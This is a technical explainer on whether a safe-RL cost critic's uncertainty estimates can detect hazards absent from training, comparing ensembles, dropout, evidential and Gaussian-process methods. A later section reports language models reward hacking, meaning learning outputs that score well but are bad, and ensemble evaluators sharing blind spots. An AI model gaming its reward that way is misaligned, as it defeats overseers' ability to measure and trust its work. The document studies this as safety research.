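# Can a learned cost critic's uncertainty detect hazards it never saw in training?

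## Cost critics, epistemic uncertainty and unmodeled hazards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, so that the agent collects more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also gives each step a cost, a number that represents harm, such as a collision or a force too great for a joint to bear.

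A cost critic is a learned function that predicts the cost that will follow if an agent takes a given action and then follows its policy. Engineers use it to stop bad actions before they happen. Some also have the critic estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and make the agent back off when that uncertainty is high, hoping to catch dangers that were absent from the training data. Whether this hope is justified depends on whether uncertainty rises near such a danger because of the danger itself or only because the input is new.

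### Reward, cost and a limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, call a policy feasible if its expected total cost stays within every limit, and look for the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. With a single cost function the problem is

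$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant steps count for less.

The limit applies only to the average cost, which makes it a fairly weak guarantee. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees in three levels and puts a bound on expected total cost in the lowest, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that always hold. If costs are not discounted, a robot with a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip can hit something on one trip in ten and still meet the limit. The formalism also depends entirely on its cost function, so a harm that the function leaves out never counts against any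 policy.

### What the critic computes

Write $Q_C(s,a)$ for the critic's estimate of the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The true value satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the future into the present step and everything after it:

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy picks there. For each recorded step, the training algorithm adds the observed cost to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state and moves the equation's left-hand side towards the sum. Repeated updates spread cost backwards to earlier actions. If a collision costs 1, every other step costs 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then an action that is certain to lead to the collision one step later ends up with a value of 0.9, and the action before that with 0.81.

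All of these numbers are based on recorded costs. The critic still outputs a value for parts of the building where the robot has never driven, but it extrapolates that value from costs recorded elsewhere.

Costs can be graded. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, use real-valued costs, which can express the force of a collision or the distance to a hazard. Much of the robotics work uses a plain 0 or 1 instead, and the critic then goes by the name of safety critic. The pattern comes from SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built around an indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ that equals 1 when state $s$ is a failure:

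$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

The factor $(1-\mathcal{I}(s))$ ends the sum at the first failure, so the value is a discounted probability of failure, between 0 and 1. SQRL trains this critic in a setting where failures do little damage. When the agent moves on to a riskier task, SQRL gives zero probability to every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and if no sampled action passes, it takes the least risky one. In a simulated world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often without the critic.

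*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) keeps the critic but changes the response by adding a second policy, trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate. This policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The method is therefore a safety filter, meaning that it checks each proposed action and substitutes a fallback for the unsafe ones. The critic trains on recorded violations before the robot starts its task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these violations by placing the agent in various positions and steering it at the nearest obstacle. Skipping this pretraining made the results much worse on a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others.

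So both systems need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent, and someone has to think of that harm before supplying them. SQRL's safety proof assumes that the pretraining data cover the states and actions that come up later, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave queries from outside the data to future work. The proof therefore does not cover unmodeled hazards, meaning sources of harm of a kind absent from the critic's training data or cost signal.

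One possible fix is to use uncertainty as a second trigger for recovery. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this while keeping the 0/1 Bellman equation and the recovery policy. The robot switches to recovery when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty passes its own threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using held-out offline data. They reason that high uncertainty marks an action for which the critic has little evidence. That seems right, but a lack of evidence doesn't show whether the action is dangerous, and the second trigger intervenes either way.

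### Two kinds of uncertainty

The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes instead from randomness in the world. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Studying the coin does not help anyone predict the next toss, but someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail can look it up in a dictionary.

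A risk estimate of 0.5 from a safety critic can reflect either kind of uncertainty. The wheels may slip on half of all runs down a wet ramp, or the robot may never have encountered the ramp in training. More data would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case, where it comes from a gap in training. Designers therefore try to measure this epistemic uncertainty separately, for instance by the spread of predictions among several separately trained critics.

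The textbook test for epistemic uncertainty is whether more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that "reducible" is blurry, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small construction in which the test fails. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training example is at 0, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit determines the label at input 1. Examples at 0 carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty at 1 stays at one bit however many of them are added, though a single observation at 1 would remove it. Unmodeled hazards look like a case of this, because a robot would learn nothing about what acid does to its tyres from more driving among boxes.

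The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also disputed. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) compares two definitions that can give opposite results. If only two models remain plausible, and one predicts "harmful" with certainty while the other predicts "harmless" with certainty, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between models. It is close to zero when defined as the number of models still plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes replacing the aleatoric-epistemic distinction altogether. Because definitions differ, two critics used in warning systems can both report "epistemic uncertainty" while measuring different things.

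### A delivery robot among crates

A delivery robot, for example, might learn to drive in a warehouse where the only hazard is hitting a crate, at a cost of 1 per hit. It then goes to work in another building, where it encounters four things. The first is a crate in a corridor, where training never put one. The second is a harmless coloured mat. The third is a puddle of acid that will eat through its tyres. The fourth is a floor panel that looks like the thousands it has already driven over but will give way because the supports underneath have corroded.

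Unlike the rest, the crate is a known hazard in a new setting. The critic has plenty of data on crates, and if it has learned that they are costly wherever they stand, it will predict a high cost and the robot will steer clear without needing an uncertainty estimate. Uncertainty would matter for the mat, the acid and the panel. Together with a stretch of ordinary floor, these three fill a table of novelty against harm, where novelty means how far an input lies from the training data, whether or not it is dangerous.

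| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | ordinary floor | weakened panel |
| **New input** | coloured mat | acid spill |

Car makers have a similar scheme in the safety standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), which sorts driving scenarios into known or unknown and safe or unsafe (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes a process in which engineers identify a hazard, which moves it from unknown to known, and then mitigate it. But "known" in SOTIF refers to what people know in advance about the situations a car may face, whereas the rows above concern the critic's input. If nobody foresaw either the acid or the corroded panel, SOTIF would class both as unknown and unsafe, even though they are in opposite rows above.

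*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes the kind of problem the weakened panel illustrates as an ordinary one in moving from simulation to the real world. Its example is a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there has no feature that registers an ambulance, so it represents a road with an ambulance and the same road without one as the same state, and it drives on confidently. An uncertainty estimate that depends only on the agent's input must therefore be the same for both roads.

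To find such blind spots, the researchers relied on an outside overseer who demonstrates the task or corrects the agent. They also assumed that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. For the delivery robot, this could be a rust stain at the edge of the panel. If the camera picks up the stain, the panel is a little less familiar and belongs somewhat closer to the bottom row. A hazard can therefore fall between rows, and its position depends on the sensors as much as on the hazard.

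### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the critic's uncertainty may depend on harm as well as novelty. Of two inputs equally far from the training data, the harmful one would tend to get the higher uncertainty. This could happen if a new hazard partly resembles one seen in training. Perhaps the edge of the puddle looks a little like the edge of a crate, so separately trained critics give conflicting predictions for the puddle but similar ones for the mat.

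The rival hypothesis is that uncertainty tracks only novelty, so it indicates hazards only where new things happen to be harmful. If so, the mat and the acid would raise uncertainty equally, and the panel would not raise it at all.

The signal could still be useful if the novelty hypothesis is true. In a chemical plant, where most unfamiliar things on the floor are probably dangerous, a pure novelty detector would detect hazards fairly well. In a furniture showroom, the same detector would keep stopping the robot for harmless objects such as rugs. Better estimation would not necessarily help. If the label 1 stands for harm in Young's construction, the correct uncertainty at the unvisited input is one bit whether or not that input is harmful.

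The hypotheses can be told apart mainly by comparing the acid with the mat. If uncertainty is reliably higher on harmful novelties than on harmless ones, over many pairs matched for novelty, that favours the harm hypothesis, and if it is about equal, that favours the novelty hypothesis. Comparing the acid with ordinary floor is easiest, but it cannot distinguish the hypotheses because both predict a rise. The crate in the corridor does not help much either, because a correct alarm there may only show that the critic has generalised what it learned about crates. If uncertainty is higher on the panel than on ordinary floor even though the sensors register no difference, one should first suspect a leak in the experiment.

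Matching for novelty is difficult because distance in raw pixels and distance in a network's internal features can rank the mat and the puddle differently. An apparent sensitivity to harm may therefore disappear under a different measure of novelty.

### Measuring detection

An uncertainty-based alarm is raised when the critic's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so neither means much alone. Some papers count "safe" as the positive class, in which case the detection rate is one minus their false-positive rate.

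Results can depend on the threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared SQRL's critic with the true safe region on a simple control problem. The critic captured most of the region, but how well it classified states depended heavily on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing one. It is the probability that a detector scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so a detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

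Balanced accuracy uses a threshold and is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases correctly let through. Plain accuracy is misleading when danger is rare. If one floor patch in a hundred is dangerous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

None of these measures corrects for the choice of test cases. For example, a detector that responds only to novelty might give every new thing the same high score and every familiar thing the same low score. Tested on acid spills against ordinary floor, it has an AUROC of 1.0. If one in ten of the harmless cases is a mat, the AUROC is still high, at 0.95, but if all of them are mats, it falls to 0.5. If the harmless cases are all ordinary floor and half of the dangerous cases are weakened panels, the AUROC is 0.75.

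## How cost critics estimate their own uncertainty

An uncertainty alarm needs a measure of how reliable a critic's cost estimate is. Designers can get one by comparing several critics, adding random noise to one critic, training a critic to output its own margin of error, or calculating it from the training data. These methods come from supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed correct answers. A critic learns partly from its own predictions, which changes what some of the methods measure.

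### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of $K$ critics with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each critic also gets its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. At run time, the robot passes the current state and proposed action through all $K$ critics and computes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs:

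$$\mu(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)^2}$$

The mean of the critics' predictions is the cost estimate. Their standard deviation measures how much the critics disagree, and designers use it as the epistemic uncertainty. If five critics predict costs of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for driving into an acid puddle, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is about 0.38.

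The method relies on training data to make the critics agree wherever there is enough of it. Where there isn't, the critics can stay far apart because they started from different random weights. Different starting weights are often enough without resampling the data. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, cite earlier experiments that got good enough results this way. They also call the size of the random starting weights an important setting of their own system. So the critics' disagreement on an input the robot has never encountered depends partly on a number that an engineer chose.

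Ensembles slow down training. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that four separate critics trained at 0.64 times the speed of one critic, and 64 trained at 0.11 times. They also tried faster designs, including a "multi-head" network in which the members share everything except their output layers. With 64 heads, it trained at 0.88 times the speed of a single critic. But on difficult maze-navigation tasks, the faster designs failed with most settings, while fully separate networks did well. Members that share layers also share features, which may make their predictions too similar.

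### Separating disagreement from noise

Some critics output a whole distribution over future costs instead of an average. Suppose member $k$ outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v_k$. If the designer pools the members' distributions, the variance of the mixture has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k v_k}_{\text{noise the members predict}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between members}}$$

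Only the disagreement between ensemble members is epistemic. On the wet ramp, where slipping is random, every member of a well-trained ensemble may output the same wide distribution. The total variance is then large even though the members agree, so an alarm based on total variance would keep going off on a ramp that the training data covers well.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, avoid this with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which they apply to an ensemble that predicts the next state rather than the cost. The same formula works for cost distributions. It takes the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how spread out the mixture is, and subtracts the average entropy of the members:

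$$D = H_\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_\alpha(p_k), \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\int p(z)^\alpha\,dz$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution from member $k$, and $\alpha$ is the order of the Rényi entropy. If all members output the same distribution, the two terms are equal and $D$ is zero, however noisy that distribution is. Seo and colleagues choose $\alpha = 2$ because the integral for a mixture of Gaussians then has an exact solution, so the robot does not have to estimate it by sampling.

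The case of two members with the same variance $v$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart is easy to work out by hand:

$$D = \log\frac{2}{1+e^{-\delta^2/4v}}$$

The result depends on the gap between the means relative to each member's standard deviation. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.38 if that standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.005 if it is 1. This seems sensible, since a small difference between two very noisy predictions means little.

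With $\alpha = 2$, the divergence can also be lower when members disagree than when they agree perfectly. For example, if two members predict the same mean but give the outcome standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the divergence is about −0.95. An alarm triggered by high values would miss this kind of disagreement.

For a safety critic, whose output is a probability of failure, the matching calculation uses Shannon entropy, and its result is called mutual information. If every member outputs 0.5, the mixture and each member have one bit of entropy, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. If half the members output 0 and the other half 1, the mixture still has one bit but the members have none, so the whole bit is epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared several such measures on classification tasks and found that mutual information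 was best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while other measures did better on other tasks. The comparison did not measure whether the out-of-distribution inputs were harmful.

When each ensemble member outputs only a point estimate, the variance across members does not mix lack of knowledge with randomness in outcomes. Hofman and colleagues describe the variance of the members' failure probabilities as one measure of epistemic uncertainty, the one that follows from a squared-error score. Designers mix the two kinds of uncertainty when they sample from the members' distributions, or pool them, and treat all the resulting variance as lack of knowledge.

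### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training update, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at run time. The robot passes the same state and action through one critic many times, with different units off each time, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the outputs as it would for an ensemble. The usual justification is that this approximates Bayesian inference. Each pattern of switched-off units stands for a sample from the posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible network given the data.

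Training and storing one network is cheap, but the repeated passes take time, and the approximation can be poor. Consider a critic with a single weight $w$ and a single input $x$. If dropout switches the unit off with probability $p$, the output is 0 when the unit is off and $wx/(1-p)$ when it is on, where the division keeps the average at $wx$. The standard deviation is

$$|wx|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

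With $p = 0.1$, this is one third of the predicted cost. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data, so once $w$ has settled, more driving over the same floor leaves the spread unchanged. This toy critic therefore fails the textbook test for epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with more data.

The dropout spread can also mislead a comparison of the rival hypotheses, because it is proportional to the predicted cost. It rises near known hazards and so looks sensitive to harm, but it adds no information beyond the cost estimate. Real critics have thousands of units whose effects partly cancel, so their spread will track predicted cost less closely. Still, anyone who finds higher dropout uncertainty near hazards should check whether it predicts harm better than the cost estimate does.

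### Evidential regression

An evidential critic produces a cost estimate and its uncertainty in one pass through one network. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced the method for ordinary prediction problems and emphasized that it needs neither repeated sampling at run time nor out-of-distribution examples in training.

Shithil and Liu apply it to the safety critic in SEVI, the robot system with a second trigger for recovery. For each recorded step, the training algorithm computes the usual Bellman target, a number between 0 and 1. It then converts the target to a logit, $z = \log\frac{y}{1-y}$, which stretches the range over the whole number line. The model treats $z$ as a noisy measurement whose mean and variance are both unknown:

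$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m, \sigma^2/\nu\big), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Together, the distributions over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ form a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, and the network outputs its four parameters, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for every state and action. (These symbols are separate from the ones used for ensembles above.) Converting $m$ back to a probability gives the risk estimate. The other three parameters give the two kinds of uncertainty:

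$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the expected noise variance divided by $\nu$, just as the variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. So $\nu$ works as a count of the evidence behind the estimate. However, the network learns to output $\nu$ by minimizing a loss function rather than by counting data, and it is unclear whether minimizing that loss can produce the right value.

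The main part of the loss rewards the network for giving high probability to the observed target. Once $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are averaged out, that probability depends only on $m$, $\alpha$ and the ratio $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$, and many pairs of $\beta$ and $\nu$ give the same ratio. With $\alpha = 2$, the pair $\beta = 1$, $\nu = 1$ fits the data exactly as well as $\beta = 1.8$, $\nu = 9$, but the epistemic variance is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A penalty term separates such pairs by discouraging large $\nu$ where predictions miss their targets, and the designer chooses its weight.

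*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) examines the method's mathematical gaps and concludes that it is a heuristic, not an exact measurement of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses a wider family of evidential methods and finds problems with identifiability and convergence. It describes the resulting epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute, meaning that an output of 0.4 may indicate more uncertainty than 0.2, but neither corresponds to a definite amount of missing knowledge.

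A relative measure may be enough for an alarm, since the designer sets the threshold using data. Shithil and Liu also found that their critic's uncertainty in one failure region fell as they trained it on more trajectories from that region, so the output responds to coverage. But that region had training data. The loss doesn't constrain $\nu$ at inputs unlike anything in the data, so its value there depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may be low.

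The case for speed is easier to assess, because Shithil and Liu timed four kinds of critic on the same tasks.

| Critic | Simulated block task | Real USB insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate only | 1.00 ms | 2.40 ms |
| Evidential | 1.00 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.00 ms | 4.21 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 7.00 ms | 8.23 ms |

The evidential critic is clearly the fastest of the three that estimate uncertainty, but even the ensemble runs well within the time available for each action, which was 100 milliseconds on the real robot and 20 in simulation. Speed would matter more with larger networks or faster control.

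### Gaussian processes and Laplace approximations

A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new input with every recorded one. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and the mathematics then supplies both a prediction and an exact variance. For a critic, $x$ is a state-action pair. If $X$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise, the epistemic variance is

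$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+\eta^2 I\big]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

Once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty in this formula depends only on how similar the new pair is to the recorded ones, so a Gaussian process measures novelty by construction. The recorded costs can affect the uncertainty only if the designer uses them to fit the kernel. If the kernel puts the mat and the acid puddle equally far from the data, both get the same uncertainty. The method is also slow on large datasets, because doubling the number of recorded pairs multiplies the work of the exact matrix inversion by about eight.

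A Laplace approximation starts from one ordinary trained network and replaces the posterior over its weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained values. The Gaussian's width depends on the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the data barely constrain that weight, and predictions that depend on it get a high variance. This requires no second training run, but the full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so engineers usually simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. The approximation also describes only networks close to the trained one, so it misses the quite different solutions that separately trained critics can reach.

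*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) compared 17 estimators on prediction tasks with real inputs and synthetic outputs, for which the correct uncertainty can be calculated. Two methods related to Gaussian processes came closest to it. One of them, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. This is encouraging for the approach, but all the tasks had fixed targets, whereas a cost critic's targets change during training.

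### Targets that are themselves predictions

A critic's target includes its own discounted prediction for the next state, so an error in that prediction shifts the target by $\gamma$ times as much and then spreads to earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 35% of the error remains ten steps back. The policy increases these errors because it tends to choose actions with low predicted cost. This favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and those underestimates then enter the targets.

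How the ensemble builds its targets determines whether uncertainty spreads backwards in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's data include many drives up to a doorway but none into the room behind it, and the current policy would enter the room. Each critic makes its own estimate of the cost of entering. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate, so the critics also come to disagree about the cost of driving up to the doorway. The alarm can then go off before the robot reaches the doorway, even though the data include many such drives.

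With shared targets, the algorithm combines the critics' estimates into one number and trains every critic on it. The estimates then match for the drive to the doorway and differ only when the robot proposes to enter the room. Kanazawa and colleagues train their ensemble this way, with the average of all critics as the target. They note that the critics' estimates converge for well-sampled state-action pairs, so disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, "or simply novelty". This disagreement reflects only the novelty of the pair itself, not that of the states it leads to.

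SEVI's evidential critic has a similar limitation. Its training targets use only the mean prediction for the next state, so uncertainty in that prediction doesn't affect what the critic learns about the current state. If the mean is steady, the critic can have low uncertainty about the current state even when the next state's prediction is a guess.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found a more serious fault in shared targets. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, and ensembles that predict reward. To be cautious, such systems subtract the standard deviation from the mean. (A cautious cost critic would add it.) Many earlier algorithms also do this inside the shared target, at every update. The researchers analysed both versions for infinitely wide neural networks, which are easier to treat mathematically. Leaving out terms that vanish with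 training, the safety margins are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\Delta)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

where $\Delta$ is a vector of differences between members that come from their random starting weights, and the matrix $B$ passes these differences back along the recorded trajectories. The square and the square root apply to each entry separately. With independent targets the square comes last, so the margin can never be negative. With shared targets, the algorithm calculates a positive spread first and then multiplies it by $B$, which can contain negative entries.

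For example, if a row of $B$ has entries 1 and −0.8, and the spreads are 0.1 and 0.5, the shared margin is $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$. The independent margin is about 0.41 if the two differences are uncorrelated. In a cost critic, a margin of −0.3 would make uncertainty about an action lower its estimated cost, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted.

To check that this can happen outside the theory, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear critics and random data. In 221 of them, the shared margin had the wrong sign for at least one state-action pair. They then compared shared and independent targets, using programs that differed by only two lines of code, in simulated mazes where a four-legged robot had to learn a route from recordings of aimless wandering. With independent targets and 64 critics, the agent scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two versions of the largest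 maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 critics.

The evidence is more mixed on easier locomotion tasks. With four critics, using the minimum prediction as a shared target worked about as well as using independent targets, and extra critics brought no clear gain. All of these scores measure task completion, not whether uncertainty was higher near a hazard. They are still a good reason to check how the targets were computed in any critic ensemble.

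### Errors that all members share

Disagreement within an ensemble of critics can reveal an error only if the critics make different errors. Random starting weights create some variety, but every critic still learns from the same costs, usually with the same architecture and sensors. Bootstrapping can't add a hazard that is missing from the dataset, because it only resamples the recorded data. If all the recorded floor was safe, every critic may predict a cost near zero for a weakened floor panel, and their disagreement will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

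The most detailed evidence on shared errors comes from language models. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. The language model often learns to give bad answers that score well, which is called reward hacking. A reward model resembles a cost critic because a policy is trained against its learned scores, but a reward model scores finished answers and does not learn from its own predictions.

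Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much an ensemble helps. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, but their scores diverged on answers that were selected for high reward or produced by a model trained for it. The scores diverged most between reward models from different pretraining runs. On two of the tasks, two such models gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

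So disagreement rose away from the training data, as the method requires. Ensembles of five also reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained in all of them. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality became too wordy, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Every ensemble member scored these flawed outputs highly, so there was little disagreement to penalise. The importance of pretraining suggests a risk for robot critics that share one image encoder. If the encoder gives the acid puddle the same features as a wet floor, every critic receives the same input for both.

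Later work suggests that more varied evaluators do not remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using several evaluator models as the source of reward. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but after long training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

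Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. The judges were language models, set to a strict standard, that accepted or rejected short factual answers. Four judges from four laboratories shared many mistakes. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. All four were especially likely to reject answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers on that subject, and models trained on the vote then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. These judges differ from one another far more than critics with different random seeds do. Their mistakes were unjustified rejections, which correspond to false alarms, so the result shows that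 judges can share errors but doesn't show that they miss the same hazards.

A simple model explains why disagreement misses such errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of judge $j$ into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. The variance of the error in the average score, and the expected disagreement $D$ (here the mean squared distance of the judges from their average), are then

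$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

Error that all the members share counts fully toward the ensemble's error but adds nothing to their disagreement. If much of the error is shared, extra members help only a little. By the formula in the same paper, when the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. Searching through more options makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the winning option is overrated grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so it is about 1.7 times higher for 1,000 options than for ten.

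No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover the error that the critics share. Suppose that five critics predict costs between 0.08 and 0.12 for crossing the weakened panel. They would give these same predictions whether the true cost is 0.1 and they are right, or the true cost is 1 and they share an error of about −0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to any ensemble unless the designer adds outside information or further assumptions.

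Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of rewards where an ensemble of critics disagrees or where human ratings vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simulations with synthetic ratings. The method assumes that the expected gap between the learned and the true reward is bounded by a function that increases with these two uncertainties. This may hold where errors come mostly from too little data, but it would fail if every critic and rater shared the same large error.

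Wizgall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without language models or policies. Under squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty at an input as

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big]}_{\text{spread of plausible true functions}} + \underbrace{\big(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)^2}_{\text{bias of the trained predictor}}$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions that are still plausible given the data, and $\hat f$ is the predictor in use. Most of the 17 estimators tracked the spread better than the full sum, because they missed the bias. A network that is too small for its task, for example, can be badly wrong with hardly any spread.

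Detecting an error that all ensemble members share therefore requires a measurement from outside the ensemble, such as a force sensor under the floor panel or an inspector's report. The outside measurement also has errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that comparing it with the ensemble cannot distinguish those errors from a shared error. They propose using two outside measurements whose errors are independent, preferably from different mechanisms.

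## Pessimistic and conservative critics: treating the unknown as costly

Disagreement between critics prevents accidents only if it changes what the robot does. One way to do this is to add the disagreement to the predicted cost, which raises the cost of actions whose estimates are uncertain. A critic that includes this penalty is called pessimistic. Conservative critics have a similar effect without measuring uncertainty, because their training raises the predicted cost of actions missing from the data.

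### Rules for adding caution

Suppose an ensemble of $K$ critics outputs cost predictions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Designers commonly turn these into one cautious estimate in one of three ways:

$$C_{\text{sd}} = \mu + k\sigma, \qquad C_{\max} = \max_i Q_i, \qquad C_{\text{CVaR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q_{(j)}$$

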